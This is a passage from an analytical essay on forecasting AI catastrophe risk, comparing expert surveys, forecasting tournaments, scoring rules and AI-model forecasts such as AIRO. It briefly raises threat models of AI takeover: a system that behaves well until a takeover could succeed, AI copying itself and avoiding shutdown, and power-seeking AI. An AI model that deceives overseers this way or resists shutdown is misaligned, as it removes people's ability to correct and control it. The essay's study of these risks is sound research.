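But the test result is the only thing observed so far. Answering questions about laboratory problems is much easier than making a virus, and the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates are both untested. The risk also depends on how people respond. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.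 These measures removed almost 90% of the increase above 0.3%, so forecasters who are wrong by years about when AI gains an ability could still be close to right about deaths.

The Riemann proof has produced a similar disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". One reason for this status is a scenario in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer to help it. The actual proof came without any such disaster, which shows that an AI can have the ability without causing one. This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose story is about an AI with a badly chosen goal and enormous power. Williams suggests that such intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a system capable of the proof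 might still struggle to plan a wedding.

There is also a limit to how much an error about timing can change a forecast of catastrophe. If catastrophe requires AGI, a forecaster who sees AGI arrive should divide their forecast by the chance they had given to its arrival. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%. If AGI does arrive by then, a superforecaster who used the 1% would multiply their risk estimate by 100, and an expert who used the 9% would multiply theirs by about 11. But if the superforecaster had thought AGI had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, their estimate would rise from 0.001% to only 0.1%.

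The record since 2022 is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of catastrophe that assume slow AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to distrust low forecasts from people who expected rapid progress but thought people would handle it. In the tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term. None of the resolved questions in the tournament or in the survey for 2025 counted deaths or damage caused by AI, so forecasters have almost no track record of predicting harm.

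## Whether forecasts of rare catastrophes can be tested

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by the end of 2031 a 0.3% chance and another gives it 3%. If the five years pass quietly, both can say they expected that. The first gave a quiet outcome 99.7% and the second gave it 97%, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only $0.997/0.97$, or about 1.03. Evidence from separate periods multiplies, so the number of quiet periods needed to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1 is

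$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.997/0.97)} \approx 110$$

The test would take 550 years, and the five-year periods would have to be comparable, which is unlikely when AI systems change every few months. More extreme forecasts are easier to test.

| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | One quiet period favours the lower by | Quiet periods needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30% | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 3% | 1.03 | 110 |
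| 0.01% | 1% | 1.01 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.001 | 3,300 |

As a rough rule, it takes about $3/p$ quiet periods to discredit a forecast of $p$ against a much lower one.

A single catastrophe would favour the 3% forecast over the 0.3% forecast by 10 to 1, cancelling out the evidence from 84 five-year periods without one. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Anyone who checks a forecast of extinction will find that it didn't happen, so the lowest forecast will score best however large the risk was. Any real test therefore has to use other events.

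### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even a long record on other events would help test forecasts of rare catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but they calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or around a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that habitual overestimates of rare events are "simply empirically undetectable".

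A footnote outlines the calculation. Let $q = 0.01$ be the lowest probability G will announce, and let $p$ be the true probability. F and G differ only when $p$ is below $q$. In those cases G's expected Brier score is worse by $(q-p)^2$, which averages over all questions to

$$\int_0^q (q-p)^2\,dp = \frac{q^3}{3} \approx 0.00000033$$

For the logarithmic score, the average gap is

$$\int_0^q \left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]dp \approx \frac{q^2}{4} = 0.000025$$

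Luck easily hides gaps this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1 per question, so after $N$ questions luck typically moves the difference between the two average scores by $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times that amount, which gives

$$N = 0.1 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

This comes to 430 million questions for the logarithmic score and 2.4 trillion for the Brier score, in line with their rough figures. (For the logarithmic score the variance is actually nearer 0.5, which would make it about two billion.)

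But nearly all of this luck arises because F and G answer different questions. One might get more near-certainties and the other more coin flips. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where they agree, and the variance of the difference between their scores falls to about $q^2/4$ for the logarithmic score and $q^4/3$ for the Brier score.

| Score | Average gap | Forecasts needed, different questions | Forecasts needed, same questions |
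|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | 430 million | 108,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | 2.4 trillion | 81,000 |

Most of the remaining 100,000 or so questions still don't help distinguish F from G. Only about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. F expects about five of those events to happen and G expects about ten, and the whole test depends on which number is closer to the actual count. An organiser who asked only about rare events would therefore need only roughly 1,000 questions. Larger errors take even fewer questions to catch. If G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, G implies only a 5% chance that none of them will happen, but almost certainly none will.

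So "undetectable" is too strong, although it fairly describes ordinary forecasting records, which contain few questions about rare events. A proper test would also be hard to set up because the events would have to be mostly unrelated. Forecasts on a thousand questions about AI accidents might all be wrong together, as those on the four AI benchmark questions were in the 2022 tournament. Someone well calibrated on dam failures and coups might still be badly wrong about an AI takeover.

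### Accurate forecasters and worried forecasters

A simpler approach is to identify the most accurate forecasters so far and see how worried they are. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-run risks, and that none of the correlations was statistically significant.

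This makes it hard to dismiss either the worried or the calm participants as bad forecasters based on their records. It also means that giving more weight to the people with the best scores wouldn't change the group's estimate of long-run risk much.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for judging long-run risk. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens any correlation between scores and worry. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The correlation between scores and worry would then be $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the study would miss it about half the time. Differences in skill are also harder to detect among people who are all fairly good, and these participants scored far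 better than the public.

Two people who were equally accurate about hydrogen prices may not make equally good long-run forecasts about AI. If one gives extinction from AI a 0.01% chance and the other gives it 10%, at least one of them is far off.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to use them to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-run risk. This would be a better test because some of the questions concern AI's effects on the economy, such as the size of the labour force in rich countries. But the results will come only a year before a forecast for the end of 2031 expires.

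### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

When nobody can wait for an outcome, organisers can score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully does best by researching it carefully too.

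Rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer as each other can fail if they all expect the others to be lazy. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting at least some forecasters whom the others trust to make an effort.

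Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each.

| Who would win the prizes | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 |
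| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Anyone, by random draw | −0.34 |

The people predicting the panel's forecasts were about as accurate as those predicting the outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. Those predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts. That measure rewards narrow ranges, so it is weak evidence of how well they judged unlikely outcomes.

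This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to try harder when a bit of research helps. Using it to forecast an AI catastrophe requires more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method assumes effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first assumption because there is so little evidence about AI catastrophe. The second became doubtful once the results of the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, were published.

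A version of Karger and colleagues' own model shows why. Let $b$ be a forecaster's honest estimate and $m$ the answer they expect from the others. If they care about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize with weight $\pi$, their best announcement is

$$f = \frac{\alpha b + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

When a forecaster's own research is the best guide to what others will say, $m$ equals $b$ and they announce what they believe. But suppose a superforecaster privately puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% and knows that the median superforecaster said 0.38% in 2022. With equal weights on the two figures, they would announce 2.7%. If they cared only about the prize, they would announce 0.38%. Forecasts could then converge from one tournament to the next without anyone learning anything about AI.

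Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest gains limited to the next one to five years would save a huge number of lives in expectation. A forecast for 2031 is just inside that range. Supporters of the method don't claim it makes the distant future predictable. The case for using it on AI would be stronger if someone had tested it on rare events, but the 2021 experiment included none.

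### Early-warning questions

Another approach is to identify events that would precede a catastrophe and ask how much each would change a forecaster's mind. Suppose a worried forecaster gives some warning sign a 30% chance of appearing by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 1%. If it doesn't appear by then, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1.4 to 1. If it does, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by 30 to 1. Either result would help more in choosing between these two forecasters than a period without a catastrophe would in choosing between catastrophe forecasts of 0.3% and 3%.

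A good warning sign has to be reasonably likely as well as alarming. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1%, and one sign has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast to 5%. If it doesn't appear, the forecast should fall to about 0.56%, because the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 1%. The expected size of the change is 0.8 percentage points. Another sign would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing, so the expected change is only about 0.1 points.

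In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this principle to find better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, then turned the responses into 75 questions with clear criteria. A tree links such questions in order, so that a forecaster can estimate how likely a later event is if an earlier one has happened. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their forecast that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

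The table shows some of the results. A question that would reveal for certain whether the extinction happens would score 100%.

| Question | Origin | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response, by 2050? | interviews | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems take away many people's rights or assets in some country by 2030? | interviews | 3.6% |
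| How much revenue does deep learning bring in by 2030? | interviews | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI at great expense by 2050? | interviews | 1.6% |
| Does an AI match human intelligence on a set of exams? | forecasting site | 0.14% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. That seems a real improvement, although eight people made these difficult estimates very quickly. Even the best question would leave these forecasters with most of their uncertainty, and it is about a disaster that people would want to prevent rather than wait to observe.

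Forecasters disagree somewhat about which signs matter. McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters mostly looked for evidence of actual harm from AI. The experts, who were much more worried, also learned a lot from questions about whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So a sign that alarms the experts might not change the superforecasters' minds, even if both groups forecast it correctly.

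The bigger problem is that an early-warning question tests only part of a forecast. If the sign appears, we learn whether the forecaster was right about it, but not whether they were right that it raises the risk of extinction from 1% to 5%. We can at least check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey expected to raise their estimate of epidemic risk if AI matched top virologists. AI has now done so, and someone could ask the experts for a new estimate.

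### Learning about large harms from small ones

Forecasters could also predict smaller AI harms, which are more common. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance each year to an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and another gives it 5%. Eighteen years without such an accident would favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, compared with 550 years for the two forecasts of catastrophe. One such accident would favour the higher forecast by 4 to 1. Smaller accidents would provide evidence even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a forecast of a harm well below a global catastrophe.

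Estimating the chance of large harms from small ones is harder, because the same record of small accidents is compatible with very different chances of catastrophe. An event that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, which is nearly six tenfold increases from 1,000. If the chance halves with each tenfold increase in deaths, such a catastrophe is about 1/60 as likely as an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the chance falls to a fifth each time, the catastrophe is about 1/13,000 as likely.

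We can learn about large asteroids from small ones because the same physics governs both. Some AI harms may be like this. A hacking tool that shuts down one hospital could shut down a hundred, so a forecaster who is good at predicting small attacks probably knows something about large ones. A takeover might be different, because an AI system planning one would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Years without small incidents would then be weak evidence of safety, and a forecaster who predicted them perfectly might still have no idea how likely a takeover was.

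### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made by AI models on a weekly dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with only one model from each family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The published forecast is the median of the four.

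AIRO defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its questions cover catastrophes from any cause and those in which AI is the proximate cause. These were the forecasts on 10 September. The last column gives the implied yearly risk from AI for the years since the previous row.

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Implied yearly risk from AI |
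|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The models' forecasts apparently imply that the risk is very low over the next year and rises quickly after that. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Experts on the LEAP panel, who answered a similar question a few months earlier, gave 2% for 2050, near the low end of the models' range, and 5% for 2100.

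AIRO also covers AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity and smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. An event can reach the threshold for one of these smaller harms through deaths, illness or economic damage. Damage of $220 billion counts the same as 100,000 deaths, so a costly cyberattack could reach the threshold without killing anyone.

The models also forecast AI capabilities six months ahead. Their median forecast for the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a 0.47% risk to about 0.67%. Somewhat faster progress over six months therefore increases the forecast risk moderately.

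The best reason to take AIRO seriously is that language models have become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" here meant the two were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

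Good Judgment, a superforecasting business, disputes the comparison. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024 and that the AI systems answered different questions. Many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps. Developers also test many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked alone under severe time pressure, and that some models copied market forecasts included in their prompts.

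These complaints are reasonable, but a direct contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points. AI has come close to the best human forecasters but hasn't overtaken them, since four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

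None of this shows that AI models can judge rare events. A model that never gave a probability below 1% would, like forecaster G, lose almost nothing in its score on a benchmark of ordinary questions. It could match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still overestimate every risk of 0.1% or less by a factor of ten or more. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and wording of the question.

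Some evidence suggests that more capable models do worse when unusual outcomes matter. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 30 models on forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse, such as epidemics, house prices and the treasuries of empires in a strategy game. Each model gave a range of outcomes with probabilities. The more capable models tended to make worse forecasts of the distant future because they put the top of the range too high. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of 1980s Brazilian inflation mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

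The growth pattern seems to cause the problem. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 in simulated epidemics but +0.61 for quantities that grew in a straight line before falling. In real measles data from 1928 to 1962, the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Telling the models what they were forecasting fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

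AI is also progressing quickly and might slow down, so AIRO's models could be forecasting too much progress and overestimating the risk. The parallel is imperfect because AIRO asks yes-or-no questions, and the more capable models did better on such questions about the strategy game. But Merrill and colleagues note that those questions used ordinary thresholds, where errors about extreme outcomes hardly affect the score. They measured capability with the same index that AIRO uses to choose its models. The models they tested scored between 114 and 155, well below the 176 that AIRO's models forecast will be reached by March, so the newest models may forecast better or worse than those tested.

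Agreement between models is also weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. Their answers were compared with those of 1,321 AI researchers.

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
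| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models' estimates are probably similar because the models were trained on similar text, including surveys of experts. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time. Estimates from newer models were also closer together than those from older ones. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but the result has several other possible explanations.

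The median of four such models is therefore much less informative than the median of four people who thought about the problem separately. AIRO's models can also search the web, where they may find the LEAP forecasts and perhaps AIRO's own. If they do, AIRO has the same problem as a reciprocal scoring tournament with published medians.

Updating every week won't produce a track record quickly, because more than 200 weekly forecasts for the end of 2030 will all depend on the same outcome and so amount to roughly one test. But AI models are easier to test than human forecasters because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring. The Forecasting Research Institute could give AIRO's models a thousand unrelated questions about rare events in the coming year, from bridge collapses to coups. If the models gave each event a 0.5% chance and those forecasts were accurate, about five events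 should happen, and the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. If none did happen, we would have good reason to think that the models exaggerate small risks, and to suspect that 0.47% is too high as well.

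## Why published risk figures for 2030 disagree

Two expert surveys from 2026 produced very different risk figures, but they covered such different events that one person could give both answers without contradiction. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030, close to the 0.47% from AIRO's models in September. In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Their highest figure, 21.5%, is about 70 times LEAP's.

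### What each survey asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's ninth wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe began with 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The catastrophe question was how likely AI is to directly cause, within some five-year period, the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period (about 800 million people).

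The MIT and Queensland researchers ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. As MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains, the catastrophic level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a vast intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The figure for each risk is the average share of points on that level. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they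 make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the results:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI has dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People use AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI concentrates power | 18% | 11% |
| Developers race each other | 16.6% | 7% |

The definition of "catastrophic" behind these figures includes large financial losses and the collapse of democracy, so the figures can easily be mistaken for chances of mass death if only part of it is quoted. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", though it gave the full definition further down. The University of Queensland (2026) included financial loss and the collapse of democracy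 in its summary. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who expected AI to cause a financial loss on that scale could have put all 100 points on "catastrophic" without expecting anyone to die.

### How much each difference matters

| Difference | Delphi study | LEAP | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | a million deaths, $100 billion or vast intangible harm | over 10% of people die | up to about 50 times, ignoring intangible harm |
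| Safeguards | none added | whatever each expert expects | about 2 times |
| People | specialists in AI risk | a broader panel | unknown, but 35 times between two groups in 2022 |
| Average | mean | median | unknown |
| Format | 100 points over five levels | one probability | unknown |

The estimate for the threshold comes from LEAP itself, because the same panel also forecast a much smaller harm: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If it does happen, the experts gave a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Together these imply

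$$0.62 \times 0.25 \approx 0.16$$

or about 16%, which is more than 50 times the 0.3% for a catastrophe. Superforecasters gave the smaller harm a 70% chance by 2050, so they were slightly more worried about it than the experts were.

The Delphi threshold sets a much higher death toll than LEAP's smaller harm but the same dollar amount. If LEAP had asked about a million deaths or $100 billion, its experts would presumably have given a probability between 0.3% and 16%. Their answer might well have been near the top of that range, because the panel thought the smaller harm would most likely come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. These could do $100 billion of damage much more easily than kill a million people.

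The Delphi question also seems to let experts add up losses over five years, while LEAP's smaller harm has to be a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would pass the $100 billion threshold. Only the losses AI caused should count, but the threshold is still not very remote. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

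Intangible harms are much harder to measure. LEAP's experts gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would still be far short of a global collapse of democracy. The Delphi researchers suspect that their own scale is inconsistent here. It puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as one million deaths, but they think it may belong with 100 million.

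The effect of safeguards is easier to estimate, because the Delphi experts answered with and without them. Pragmatic efforts cut the figure for dangerous capabilities by a factor of 1.8 and the figure for racing by about 2.4. LEAP's 0.3% already allows for whatever safeguards each expert expects. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. (The Delphi researchers kept "pragmatic" vague on purpose, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.)

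The Delphi experts' mean of 21.5% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is compatible with a median as low as LEAP's only if the panel was very divided. If half of the experts had answered 0.3% or less, the other half would have had to average about 43% to produce that mean. The choice of average probably explains some of the gap, but we would need the individual answers to know how much.

The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Someone with no idea how harmful a risk was might give 20 points to each of the five levels, which would produce a 20% chance of catastrophe. Every risk on the list, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic efforts.

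Changing the format of the extinction question changed the public's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in odds. That seems right for extinction, but fewer of the Delphi experts would have had a considered view on whether false information would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Asking a random half of them for a direct probability would have shown how much the format mattered.

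The 2022 tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of people can matter, because superforecasters and experts on AI answered identical questions. These were their median forecasts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

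The AI experts' 0.35% for 2030 is almost the same as the LEAP experts' 0.3% four years later. The Delphi experts may be more worried than either group, because they specialise in AI risk, some of them nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks closest to their own work. The Delphi researchers acknowledge all of this and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

The threshold and the safeguards could together change the answer by a factor of about 100, more than the whole gap. But the threshold could add at most 16% on the LEAP side, and each Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. The risks are not independent, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers also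 did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. So the two panels probably disagree somewhat, but nobody can say by how much.

### Why medians don't combine like one person's probabilities

LEAP also asked for estimates of the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

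| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Forecasters on both sides thought that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of people, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules.

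It is tempting to work backwards from these figures to the chance of rapid progress. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the row for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, the row for 2050 would imply 25% and the row for 2100 would imply 38%. One person could not hold all three views. LEAP's scenarios also include moderate progress, which might account for the difference, but medians can fail to fit together even when every individual is consistent. Here are three imaginary experts who all put the risk at 0.08% if progress is slow:

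| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Expert B | 5% | 1% | 0.13% |
| Expert C | 30% | 20% | 6.1% |
| Median | 30% | 1% | 0.13% |

Combining the median chance of rapid progress with the median risks gives 0.36%, nearly three times the true median of 0.13%. The 16% estimate for LEAP's smaller harm has the same weakness.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

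An early LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid progress", at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the share of panellists expected to choose an outcome is not the probability of that outcome, just as a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not give him a 55% chance of winning.

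Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and $b$ the share they expect to choose it anyway if it does not. The average share they should expect is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it does not | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
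|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The institute chose this wording because nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them best. After Bouchard and titotal objected, the institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as an expected share of panellists.

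Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The survey offered no slower scenario. One of the report's authors replied that panellists who expected less could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. Both points are fair, but the 0.08% risk under "slow progress" is not an estimate for a world in which AI stops improving.

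### Eight weeks of argument

Better wording would not remove every disagreement. The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the estimates of experts and superforecasters closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they stayed apart. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

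In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, with 22 people, as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is a poor measure of how far apart experts usually are.

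Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median forecasts that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100:

| | Before | After |
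|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The work later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The institute considered four possible causes of the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against one of them, that people had not made an effort or had not understood each other, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

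Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations and would worry more if this happened, while the concerned group would be reassured if it did not. The participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

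Their long-term expectations differed much more. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups, however, gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

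The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The gap also depends on the threshold. When the institute asked how likely it was that 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%, so the gap was 32-fold instead of 170-fold.

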